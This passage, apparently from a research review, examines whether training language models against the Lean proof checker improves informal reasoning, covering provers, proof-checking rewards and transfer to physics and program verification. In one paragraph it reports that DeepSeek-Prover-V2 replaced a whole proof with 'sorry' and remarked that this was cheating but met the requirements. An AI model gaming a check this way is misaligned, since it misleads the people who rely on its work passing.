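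Also, the prover started from V3-Base, not from V3, which is V3-Base with different post-training. Jiang and colleagues don't report how V3-Base does on these problems, but it would probably do worse than V3. If so, the prover's training did improve its informal reasoning, up to about V3's level. That would be unsurprising, since the prover learned its written plans from V3.

### What the Lean reward can't see

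The Lean column in the table suggests why training against a proof checker may be a poor way to improve informal reasoning. Jiang and colleagues examined the Lean code that followed each of R1's 71 correct informal proofs on FATE-H. In 70 of the 71, the code used library theorems that don't exist or misused real ones, and in 70 it broke Lean's rules about syntax, types or proof structure. The prover made the first kind of mistake in 35 of its 39 correct cases and the second in 36. Very few of either model's Lean proofs departed from the informal argument before them.

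If a developer trained R1 on FATE-H with GRPO, the 71 sound arguments and the 29 unsound ones would all earn a reward of 0, so R1 would learn nothing from them. On easier theorems some attempts would pass, but often the difference between passing and failing would be a correctly remembered lemma name, which doesn't help with a chemistry question or a Python program. An answer key has its faults, but it would reward many sound arguments on problems at this level if the problems had numerical answers.

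This argument is weaker for the theorems that provers actually train on. DeepSeek chose problems that the fine-tuned model could already solve sometimes, mostly at high-school level, where lemma names are less of an obstacle. It would be worth measuring how often failures in such training come from bad mathematics rather than bad Lean, because the reward is informative about reasoning only to the extent that the failures come from the mathematics.

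### "Effective reflection"

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between R1 and the prover to effective reflection, their term for the ability to find a flaw in one's own argument, work out what is wrong and repair it. V3 mostly didn't attempt this, and tended to skip the hard part of a problem or cite it as a known result. The prover went into more detail and often announced a change of approach, but these changes seldom fixed anything.

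One of their examples is to prove that no group with 56 elements is simple, which means showing that any such group has a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. If there is only one subgroup of size 7, it is normal. Otherwise there are eight, which together contain 8 × 6 = 48 elements of order 7. The remaining 8 elements are just enough for one subgroup of size 8, which must then be normal.

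The prover produced this argument early on, then tried a slightly different count, then an argument about how the group acts on its subgroups, and finally returned to its first idea. It missed a counting error along the way. Its text repeatedly mentioned better and more straightforward ways but never identified what was wrong with the earlier ones.

R1 sometimes did better. In a problem about polynomials, it needed an ideal (a special subset of a ring) with certain properties. It proposed several that came from complex numbers, found that none worked, and worked out from this that it had to use real numbers instead. But in a problem about groups with 1,785 elements, R1 narrowed the possibilities to eight cases, found that a certain subgroup has 255 elements in one of them, and later assumed that this was true in all eight, which made the proof invalid.

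Jiang and colleagues also saw behavior in the prover that they didn't see in the other two models. In one attempt, it replaced the whole proof with `sorry` and wrote that this was cheating but met the requirements. In another, it misread Lean's definition of the height of an ideal and concluded that the problem was false. Doubting the statement is less strange for a prover than for a general-purpose model, since machine-translated theorems are sometimes false.

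The accuracy figures are measurements, but the claim about effective reflection is an interpretation of selected examples, with no count of how often each model found and repaired a mistake. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the prover's specialised training caused the weakness, and say that confirming it would take further work.

The set-up also made informal reasoning look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues gave R1 the FATE-X problems again with different instructions. It got 43% of informal proofs right when asked only for mathematics, 39% when also shown the Lean statement, and 33% when asked for a Lean proof. These differences are small for 100 problems, so it is uncertain how much asking for Lean lowers the score. They didn't repeat this test with the provers, so nobody knows how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would do if asked only for mathematics.

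### Reflection that faded during training

Other evidence comes from following a single prover through training. In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two existing 7B provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT and Goedel-Prover-SFT, in three stages each.

They first fine-tuned the provers on about 220,000 theorems with proofs and explanatory comments, then tried to teach them to check their own work. They gave Anthropic's model Claude a failed proof and a correct one, in some cases with Lean's error message, and asked it to describe how someone might notice the mistake in their own proof, without revealing that it had seen the solution. Finally, they used GRPO, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted and penalizing the rest.

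| Share of miniF2F test problems solved within 32 attempts | Start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT | 48.2 | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| From Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that self-checking weakened during reinforcement learning, even as scores rose. They give no figures for the weakening. They suspect the cause is the base model, which is much weaker than the models that usually benefit from this kind of training in ordinary mathematics.

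The reward may also have played a part. Claude could see the correct proof when it wrote the self-checks, so the provers had learned to imitate the wording of a check, which is easier than learning to find an unknown error. GRPO reinforces a habit only if attempts that show it succeed more often. If the copied self-checks rarely led to a better proof, the reward would not have reinforced them.

That would be true of any reward based on success alone, including one for correct answers to ordinary math problems. Without a matching run on informal mathematics, the Leanabell result can't show that a proof checker is worse for reflection than an answer key. Its advantage over the other comparisons is that the models before and after reinforcement learning differ only in the training against Lean.

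### The case that provers keep their informal skill

DeepSeek's own evidence looks more favorable. The company picked 15 algebra and number theory problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. DeepSeek-V3 answered 8 correctly in ordinary language, taking the most common answer from 16 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote valid Lean proofs for 6. DeepSeek sees this as a sign that the gap between informal and formal reasoning is closing.

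However, V3 had to find each answer, while the prover was given the answer and had to prove it. The prover also had up to 512 attempts, and with 32, it solved only 4 problems. Because the developers never gave the prover the problems in their ordinary form, the comparison doesn't show whether it could still solve them that way.

A better argument is that written reasoning helps the prover earn its reward. When it reasoned in words first, the 671B prover solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts, compared with 73.8% when it wrote only Lean. On PutnamBench, which has 658 university competition problems, it solved 49 with reasoning and 16 without, given 1,024 attempts. If better plans lead to more valid proofs, then rewarding valid proofs will tend to favor better plans, even though Lean doesn't check the plans. Training on proofs without written reasoning, as He and colleagues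 did, has no such effect.

Writing a formal proof can also expose a mistake in the mathematics. On the problem about groups with 1,785 elements, R1 first wrote a count that left out some of the elements, and corrected it only when it tried to state the count in Lean. Jiang and colleagues found only a few cases like this, and in each the model went back to ordinary language to fix the mistake. Still, a model that learned to do this regularly would have a skill that is useful well beyond Lean.

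Some transfer is also plausible, at least for base models, because Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on almost any subject with checkable answers raised scores on easy math, code and science tests. Lean training with long written reasoning might do the same. But a prover gives its answers as Lean code, so it wouldn't practice boxing a final number, which helps a lot on math tests.

### How much comes from the Lean reward?

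None of the three comparisons includes a matching run on informal math or a test of coding or science, and each also has its own weaknesses.

| | Kimina 7B prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Leanabell-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | itself before reinforcement learning |
| Same starting model? | doubtful | yes, V3-Base | yes |
| How it learned | probably imitation of a larger prover | imitation, then Lean reward | imitation, then Lean reward |
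| Effect of Lean reward separated from imitation? | no | no | yes |
| Equal amount of informal math training to compare with? | no | no | no |
| Had to write Lean during the test? | no | yes | yes |
| Measure of informal skill | final answers | marked proofs | researchers' impression |
| Coding or science tests? | none | none | none |

The most relevant comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but the two models differ in more than whether they were trained against a proof checker. DeepSeek trained R1 on code and other subjects as well as mathematics. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* gives the size of each iteration but not the number of iterations, so outsiders can't tell whether the prover had as much reinforcement learning as R1. If R1 had much more, its advantage might have little to do with Lean.

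The amount of learning matters for the smaller provers too. In both Leanabell runs, reinforcement learning raised the miniF2F score by less than 2 points, or about four of the 244 test problems, while Huan and colleagues' math run raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. A model that hardly improves at its own task has little improvement to transfer to other tasks, as with Gemma in the math-only experiments. Provers that start reinforcement learning after heavy fine-tuning on Lean may show little transfer just because the reinforcement learning changes them so little.

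The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of coding and science tests. The results for the Kimina prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 concern other kinds of mathematics, the area closest to formal proof. If training on Lean proofs helps little there, it would be surprising if it helped much in chemistry or law. The effect on coding is harder to predict. Lean is itself a programming language, so practice at fitting types and tracking what is still to prove might help with programming even if it did nothing for informal proofs.

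Researchers could close part of this gap without training anything. Zhang and colleagues released all their intermediate models, so anyone could run ordinary math, coding and science tests on Leanabell-Prover before and after reinforcement learning. That would separate the effect of the Lean reward from that of imitation. We could conclude little if the scores didn't change, because the gains in Lean itself were so small, but a clear loss on tests outside Lean would be the first good evidence that the reward itself does harm.

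## Can a proof checker improve ordinary reasoning by other means?

Formal tools can help a model even if it doesn't write formal proofs. Researchers have used Lean to grade proofs written in ordinary language, then trained models on those grades to check mathematics. They have also used Lean to choose among several answers to a question, and used the rules of formal logic to generate practice problems in English. Training on graded proofs or logic problems changes a model's parameters, so any improvement stays with the model. Using Lean to choose among answers doesn't change the model, so it helps only while the extra software is running.

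### Marking proofs written in ordinary language

A proof has no final answer to check, and paying people to mark proofs step by step is expensive. PRM800K, a set of human-marked solutions, needed about 800,000 labels even though the solutions are short. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, had Lean do most of the marking:

1. They took about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean and asked a Claude model to prove each one in numbered steps. Each step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code for it. The model never saw Lean's response, so it couldn't repair its mistakes.
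2. Lean checked the code. Steps before the first failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and all later ones got the label "incorrect".
3. A language model read Lean's error message and judged whether the fault lay in the mathematics or only in the code. It had one chance to fix a coding slip. The researchers discarded proofs whose first failure was still in the code.
4. They trained a checker on the sentences and labels alone, without the Lean code.

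This gave them 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them with an error, and 152,005 labelled steps.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to mark these proofs. Seventy percent of the reward depended on the steps and the rest on the overall verdict. If a proof contains an error, the step part is the share of correct steps marked correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps marked incorrect. For example, if the last four steps of a ten-step proof are wrong and the model flags only the last two, the reward is 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. If the model marks everything correct, the reward is zero.

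For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on PRM800K's human labels and a third on ordinary math problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. Each copy received the same number of updates. The last column gives the scores of Claude Opus 5, a much larger model, without special training.

| Test of proof checking | Start | Trained to solve problems | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels | Claude Opus 5 |
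|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |

Lean's labels beat the human labels on four of the five tests. The exception was ProcessBench, which uses short solutions like those in PRM800K. One of the five, LeanPRM-Bench, comes from the same process and the same Claude models as the training data, so the other four are better evidence.

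Some of the improvement over the starting model comes from learning the answer format. Hard2Verify averages accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, so random guessing would score 50. The starting model scored 37.1 because unreadable responses count as wrong. Learning the format matters less for the comparison between Lean and human labels, since both copies of the model practised the same format.

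The results for the copy trained to solve problems suggest that ordinary math training may transfer poorly, even to a closely related skill. The copy's accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got no better at checking proofs. The format may have hidden some improvement on Hard2Verify, but on IMO-GradingBench its score stayed close to the 50 expected from guessing.

The "correct" labels appear more reliable than the error labels. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 read samples of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only 1 of 52 proofs that the method had labelled correct. But for each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, which make up about half the errors in the final set, it judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. A step that Lean accepts is very likely right, but Lean may reject a sound step because the model translated it into Lean incorrectly.

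Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) found a similar asymmetry in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, where they translated 187 yes/no logic questions into Lean. Lean's results matched those of their rule-following program on 99.0% of the 105 questions whose answer was yes, but on only 71.7% of all the questions, which works out to about 37% of the other 82. Lean's failure to prove a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

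Labels are more reliable when the text is already close to formal logic. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses formal verification to train models on logic problems in ordinary language. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of reasoning steps and agreed with the automatic logic solvers on 1,952 of the 1,957 steps the solvers could settle.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that their study lacks a control checker trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model instead of Lean. PRM800K contains short solutions and LeanPRM contains whole proofs, so LeanPRM's advantage could come from practice on proofs rather than from Lean. A strong model might label the proofs as well as Lean does, since Claude Opus 5 already checks proofs better than the trained checker on all five tests, though only barely on PRMBench.

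Earlier work provides some support. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) trained checkers on steps that Z3, a logic solver, and Isabelle, another proof assistant, labelled in formal tasks. On average, these checkers beat others on tests of informal reasoning.

A better checker doesn't necessarily make a better problem solver. The Lean-trained checker picked a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using such checkers to reward models that write proofs, but leave this to future work.

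### Choosing among answers

Suppose a question asks for the smallest number C that makes an inequality hold for every vector, and the correct answer is 4. A model tries eight times, sometimes answering 4 and sometimes 5. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses Lean to choose between the two answers. A translator model turns the question and each proposed answer into a theorem, such as "the smallest such C is 4". A prover tries to prove each theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The system then takes the most common answer among those with a proof. If too few attempts support that answer, it falls back on a majority vote over all eight.

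The abstract gives relative gains of up to 1.91% on MATH500 and 8.33% on a set of contest problems, for a 7B model whose answers a strong reward model was already ranking. The model's MATH500 score rose from 62.6 to 63.8, or six more problems out of 500, and its contest score rose from 30.0 to 32.5, or one more problem out of 40. A weaker model, whose answers were chosen by majority vote alone, gained more on MATH500, from 33.8 to 36.4. With GPT-4o-mini as the translator, the weaker model scored 33.8 again, so a poor translator removed the whole benefit.

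A wrong translation can make the theorem for a correct answer false or meaningless, so the system rejects that answer. It can also make a wrong answer provable. For example, if the translator drops the word "smallest" from the question about C, the theorem for 5 becomes true, because the inequality that holds for 4 also holds for 5.

*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) describes a method that translates one answer into a Lean theorem, checks that Lean accepts the theorem as well formed, and then swaps the other answers into it. When Gemini 3 Pro's answers to AIME 2024 were translated separately, the theorem for the correct answer was not well formed a third of the time, while with swapping it always was. The method also needed about a fifth as many translations and picked the correct answer more often in all 12 combinations of model and test, by 0.7 to 23.3 points.

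Those gains don't show that Lean improved on the model's own judgment. The method returns the model's highest-ranked answer whose theorem is well formed, but it doesn't prove the theorem, which could be false. The main comparison is with separate translation, not with taking the model's first choice. On MATH500, Gemini's list included the correct answer for 80.6% of problems, and the method picked it for 79.4%. Because the filter is so weak, the correct answer must nearly always have been first when it was on the list, so accepting the first choice would probably have worked about as well. The swapping method mostly avoids rejecting good answers because of bad translations.

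Requiring a proof as well would make the check much stronger, but the prover rarely succeeded. With one attempt per answer, accuracy fell to between 4% and 31%. Incorrect answers also received complete proofs about 7% of the time. If seven wrong answers each had an independent 7% chance of being proved, at least one would be proved about 40% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because a mistake in a shared theorem tends to affect several answers at once.

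Feng and Shi added their method to a system like FANS, which requires proofs and uses majority voting. The method saved most of the translation work but hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 88.2 to 88.6 on MATH500, fell from 62.7 to 61.4 on AMC contest problems and stayed the same on AIME.

### A prover as a second opinion

*Let's Reason Formally* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines formal and informal reasoning at answer time. It uses a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, and a Lean prover, Kimina 7B, without training either further. Qwen3-8B rewrites the question as a claim that an answer exists, and a translator puts the claim into Lean. Kimina then receives both the original question and the Lean theorem. It usually works out the answer in words before writing any Lean, so Qwen3-8B can read the answer from Kimina's reasoning.

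With 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share of MATH500 problems solved at least once from 85.2% to 89.8%, and the number of AMC problems solved from 66 to 70 of 83. When Qwen3-8B took the prover's place, the method still solved 88.3% of MATH500 problems and 67 AMC problems, so most of the MATH500 gain came from the new way of posing the problem rather than from the prover. On the problems that only the combined method solved, Qwen3-8B alone typically got stuck rechecking its work and gave no answer, even with 64 attempts. The researchers capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so a longer limit might have closed some of the gap.

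The result of Lean's check plays no part in choosing the answer, which the researchers list as a limitation. Their example, the question about C, shows how a translation error can go unnoticed. The question uses the ordinary length of a vector (the square root of the sum of squares). The printed Lean theorem writes the vector as a plain pair, and Lean's mathematics library defines the length of a pair as the larger of its two entries, ignoring signs. This changes the smallest C from 4 to √13, or about 3.6. Proving that a smallest C exists wouldn't reveal the error.

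These methods help a model only while it is using them. Developers could make the gain last by training the model on solutions that Lean has confirmed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite a project, *Theorem Prover as a Judge*, that selects solutions for fine-tuning this way.

### Practice on invented logic problems

Formal logic can also supply the training problems. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds a chain of up to eight deductions from about 50 rules, then turns it into English. The program fills the sentences with randomly chosen words, so the facts are invented and the model has to rely on the logic. It also adds misleading statements, such as a rule with one of its conditions missing. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 of these problems with their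 worked steps, then gave the models 31 tests, usually with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Tests | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Math | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.8 | 36.4 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, three examples | 61.9 | 65.3 | 82.1 | 83.6 |
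| BIG-Bench Hard, no examples | 36.5 | 38.7 | 50.1 | 60.8 |

The abstract mentions gains of up to 10 points in math and coding, but that is the best result on a single test. The 70B model's averages rose by 3.3 points in math and 6.2 in code. Results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, suggest that part of the improvement is in how the 70B model answers. It gained 10.7 points with no examples to copy but only 1.5 with three. The 8B model doesn't show this pattern.

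These gains came from imitation, which did harm in the math-only experiments. Morishita and colleagues used a method that keeps the parameters close to their original values. Without it, the model did worse than before training, probably because the invented facts displaced real ones.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tried reinforcement learning instead. Their program gives the model facts and rules about made-up properties, then four statements, only one of which follows from those facts and rules. The model earns the reward by choosing that statement. The training uses no proof checker because the program already has the answer.

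They trained Qwen3-4B separately on five kinds of logic, from simple "if-then" rules to a version with "and", "or", "not" and "for all". The model's average score on six math tests and two science tests rose from 49.4 to about 52 with the simplest logic and to 60.1 with the richest. Richer logic also helped more when the number of training steps was about the same (a gain of 6.3 points against 2.3). Similarly, Morishita and colleagues found that a corpus with only two deduction rules helped their models less than one with 50.

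Supervised fine-tuning didn't reproduce the gains, and neither did reinforcement learning with a reward that ignored whether the answer was correct. That makes it less likely that the model had only learned the answer format. But Wang, Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, and it began to reason at length during training. It can already do that with thinking on, so a user might get some of the gain just by changing that setting. The researchers don't compare the trained model with Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

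Even in logic, the models trained on the deepest problems did no better than guessing when a problem needed about three times as many steps as the hardest ones in training.

Several other groups have found gains in mathematics:

- *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) added synthetic logic problems to a set of old AIME problems and gained 3.0 to 3.7 points on average on newer AIME papers and MATH500. Adding puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract patterns, to that mixture went with AIME scores 3.9 to 5.0 points lower. These are differences of one or two problems on a 30-problem test.
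- *LogiNumSynth* (2025) fine-tuned models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on problems that combine logic and arithmetic. Scores rose on tests from GSM8K to AIME, and one model gained 10.2 points on FOLIO, a logic test.
- *Logic Before Language* (2026) trains a new model only on formal derivations before it sees any ordinary text. The logic stage has its own vocabulary, so whatever carries over has to be in the layers that both stages share.

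These studies differ in their problems, models and training methods, so they support the general idea without replicating one another's results.

The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from training on synthetic logic problems. This method uses formal logic to write problems with known answers, but it doesn't need a proof checker during training. The evidence for its effect on code comes mostly from Morishita and colleagues' study of 2024 models, because the eight tests in the 2026 study cover only math and science. Neither study tested tool use. Training on Lean's labels also produced a lasting gain, but in a model that checks mathematical proofs, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have not yet tried the method on code or science.

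## Do theorem provers carry over to other formal work, and do general models do it better?

Provers trained mainly on contest mathematics keep some of their skill in other Lean work. Open provers with 7 to 32 billion parameters have beaten general-purpose models of about the same size on physics and research mathematics, and one beat OpenAI's o3 at proofs about small programs. But the strongest general-purpose models usually beat the provers when they could read the definitions a proof depended on or use Lean's error messages.

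All of these tasks still require writing Lean, so a prover that succeeds at them may only have become better at Lean. A prover that fails at them probably hasn't gained much in chemistry or web browsing either.

### Small programs and whole codebases

Lean theorems can be about software as well as numbers. Suppose a function deletes the item at position k from a list. Its specification requires k to be a valid position and says that the result is one item shorter, the items before k stay the same, and the later items each move forward one place. A proof shows that the function meets this specification for every list, whereas tests only cover the lists tested.

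In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 189 small programs like this one and asked models to prove that each meets its specification. With one attempt per program, Goedel-Prover-V2, an open prover with 32 billion parameters, succeeded on 11.2%. The best of the ten general-purpose models, o3, succeeded on 4.9%. When models could revise their proofs using Lean's error messages, the best result after 64 rounds was 20.1%. Both provers and general-purpose models did better by revising than by making the same number of fresh attempts.

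The same prover did much worse on real verification projects. In *VeriSoftBench*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 theorems from 23 public Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, programming languages and cryptographic circuits. They ran each model twice, once with a prompt containing only the definitions and lemmas that the human proof relied on, without the lemmas' proofs, and once with as much of the whole project as would fit.

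| Model | Relevant definitions only | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32B) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The set-up favored the general-purpose models. They had eight attempts at each theorem and up to three rounds of repair per failed attempt, or up to 32 drafts. Goedel-Prover-V2 had eight drafts and no repair, because Xin and colleagues considered it a system with its own feedback loop. Repair would probably have helped it, but on the small programs no model exceeded 20.1% even with 64 rounds, less than double the prover's score from a single attempt. So repair alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap with Gemini.

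A likelier cause is that every verification project defines its own objects. Counting indirect dependencies, a theorem in VeriSoftBench relies on about 38 definitions and lemmas from its project, compared with three for a small program in VERINA and none for a problem in PutnamBench, the collection of university contest problems. A prover can't have memorized lemmas that exist only in one project. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse as the chains of dependencies got longer, falling from 38.0% with chains of one to three links to 21.1% with seven or more. (Those rates don't fit well with its overall 41.0%, so the trend is more useful than the levels.)

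The two studies also used different general-purpose models: Ye and colleagues used models from around mid-2025, and Xin and colleagues used newer ones. Progress in these models may explain part of the reversal. Xin and colleagues say their experiment doesn't isolate why the prover did badly.

Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, did much better. It combines a general-purpose model that reasons in words with specialised components that write Lean. On 100 of the theorems, which Xin and colleagues adapted to work with it, Aristotle proved 69 and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65, a difference that could easily be chance. This test was easier than the main one because both systems could see the earlier lemmas in the same file. Without those lemmas, Gemini proved only 41. The result, measured by an outside group rather than Harmonic, shows that a system with specialised parts can work outside mathematics.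 It doesn't show how much those parts contributed, because Aristotle also runs a long search with access to a compiled copy of the project.

### Physics

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, turned 200 problems from physics textbooks and contests into Lean theorems. In one, an object's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres, and the model has to prove that the object's acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity is −2 m/s. The units are part of the theorem, so the researchers wrote a library, PhysLib, that defines quantities such as length and force and proves basic facts about them. Each model had 16 attempts per problem with the library in its prompt and 16 without it.

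| Model | Without the library | With the library | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% | 3.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.0% | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 9.0% | 12.5% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B (general) | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B (general) | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 2.0% | 13.0% | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (general) | 2.0% | 34.5% | 32.5 |
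| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 7.5% | 39.5% | 32.0 |

The paper prints Qwen3-8B's two overall scores the wrong way round. Its scores on the three difficulty levels add up to the figures above.

The provers solved about twice as many problems as general-purpose models of their own size, and without the library they beat even Gemini 2.5 Pro. This shows transfer from mathematics to physics within Lean. Access to the library changed the ranking, because Gemini and Claude gained about 32 points from it and the provers gained about 3.

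Li and colleagues conclude that provers transfer poorly to physics, especially when problems involve new definitions. But the two small general-purpose models also gained only 4.5 points, so learning new definitions from a prompt seems to depend more on a model's size than on whether it was trained as a prover. Size could also explain the results of VeriSoftBench, which compared a 32-billion-parameter prover with some of the strongest models then available.

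In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025) tested much larger provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion parameters and Kimina-Prover with 72 billion. Most of the researchers work at Axiomatic AI, the company that built both the Ax-Prover system and the two new test sets. One set has 100 exercises from an abstract algebra textbook and the other has 134 theorems from quantum theory. The Ax-Prover system is Claude Sonnet 4 with tools to edit Lean files, read errors, inspect unfinished goals and search for lemmas.

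| Test | Sonnet 4 alone | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Sonnet 4 with Lean tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 5% | – | 28% | 51% |
| Abstract algebra | 8% | 13% | 24% | 64% |
| Quantum theory, easier | 54% | 72% | 88% | 100% |
| Quantum theory, harder | 18% | 34% | 48% | 92% |

(The table leaves out Kimina-Prover's contest score, which comes from its own training run, and the paper's totals for quantum theory, which don't agree with the scores on the two halves.)

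Both provers beat Sonnet working alone on every new set. Breen and colleagues describe abstract algebra as far from what the provers trained on, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did nearly as well there as on contest problems. The sets differ in difficulty, so the prover may still have lost some ability on algebra, but the result doesn't look like a failure to generalize.

With tools, the same Sonnet model beat both provers by a wide margin. Each system officially had one attempt, but the provers had to write a whole proof without feedback from Lean, while Ax-Prover could call the model up to 200 times in 25 minutes. Running 1,000 problems cost about $4,000 with Ax-Prover and $300 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could have made about 13 attempts at each problem for the same money. That comparison would have narrowed the gap, but Breen and colleagues didn't run it on the new sets.

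One failure suggests that unfamiliar definitions do cause some of the trouble. A theorem about quantum observables used a definition written for that file, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 treated one part of the definition as the wrong type. An error message would have reported the mismatch, but the prover never received one.

### Real research projects

Research formalization combines unfamiliar definitions with hard mathematics. In the Princeton-led study *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) cut files from 27 Lean projects at a chosen point. They gave the model everything above the cut, along with the matching passage from the mathematical source, and asked it to write the next definition, theorem statement or proof. The model had one attempt and no access to Lean.

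A proof is correct if it compiles, because the statement is fixed. A statement written by a model can compile but have the wrong meaning, so a language model judged whether each one matched the statement in the project.

| Model | Proofs completed | Statements that compile | Statements that match the project's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.2% | 74.4% | 30.4% |
| The same, trained on Lean projects | 20.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% |
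| Qwen3-32B | 9.6% | 58.0% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.4% | 64.7% | 33.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-32B | 24.4% | 78.4% | 28.8% |

(The statement scores for gpt-oss-120b leave out nine tasks on which it returned no code.)

Goedel-Prover completed 61 of the 250 proofs, while Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of the same size, completed 24. This is the best evidence that skill at contest proofs carries over to research mathematics. The prover was less good at deciding what to prove. It wrote more statements that compiled than any other model, but only 37% of those were the right ones, compared with 41% for Qwen3.8-27B before training and 56% after it.

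Khaitan and colleagues trained the model on only 3,256 examples from 141 other projects, which took about 8.5 hours on a GPU. They added a small set of new parameters and left the original ones unchanged. The model learned to imitate the projects' Lean code, with no feedback on whether its own attempts compiled. After training, it completed 51 proofs, up from 28, a gain of 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.8 to 13.6).

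All the training examples came from places where the Lean code departs from the paper it formalizes, for instance because the project had to add an assumption the paper leaves unstated. The researchers believe this is why the training worked. They also trained a version only to predict the kind of departure, and its gain in proofs was small and not significant, so practice at writing the Lean mattered. But they did not train a comparison model on ordinary passages from the same projects, and that training might have helped just as much.

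The study tested models only in Lean, so the gain it found shows transfer from one set of Lean projects to another. It also ran Qwen3.8-27B with thinking mode off and included none of the strongest closed models, so the general-purpose side of the comparison is weaker than in the tests of program verification and physics.

### A general coding agent as the prover

The reverse approach is to give a general model access to Lean. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.5 with no further training. The researchers connected the agent to tools for running Lean, finding relevant theorems and working out proofs in words. The agent proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, and worked with mathematicians to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, a general inequality about integrals.

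Its designers argue that such a system improves whenever someone swaps in a better model. The choice of model matters. In *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent's score on 30 olympiad-style problems fell from 23 to 13 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus 4.5.

Those problems come from Lean-IMO-Bench, for which Kung and colleagues wrote Lean versions of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half of them "basic" and half "advanced". Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own, with 128 attempts at each problem, proved six of the basic ones (20.0%) and one of the advanced ones (3.3%). Human experts gave the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.2% on the basic problems and 17.6% on the advanced ones for a single attempt in ordinary language.

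The informal and Lean scores aren't quite comparable. The informal percentages exactly match 116 and 37 marks out of 210, which fits 30 problems marked out of 7, so they probably include partial credit, which Lean doesn't give. Even so, an older model with one attempt did far better in natural language than a newer model did in Lean with 128 attempts.

Kung and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is writing valid Lean, not the mathematics. In a second test, which supports this more directly, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct informal proof and asked it only to translate the proof into Lean. It solved the same shares of problems as it had without the proof, 20.0% and 3.3%. If it had lacked only the mathematical idea, the proof should have helped.

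### How LEAP closes the gap

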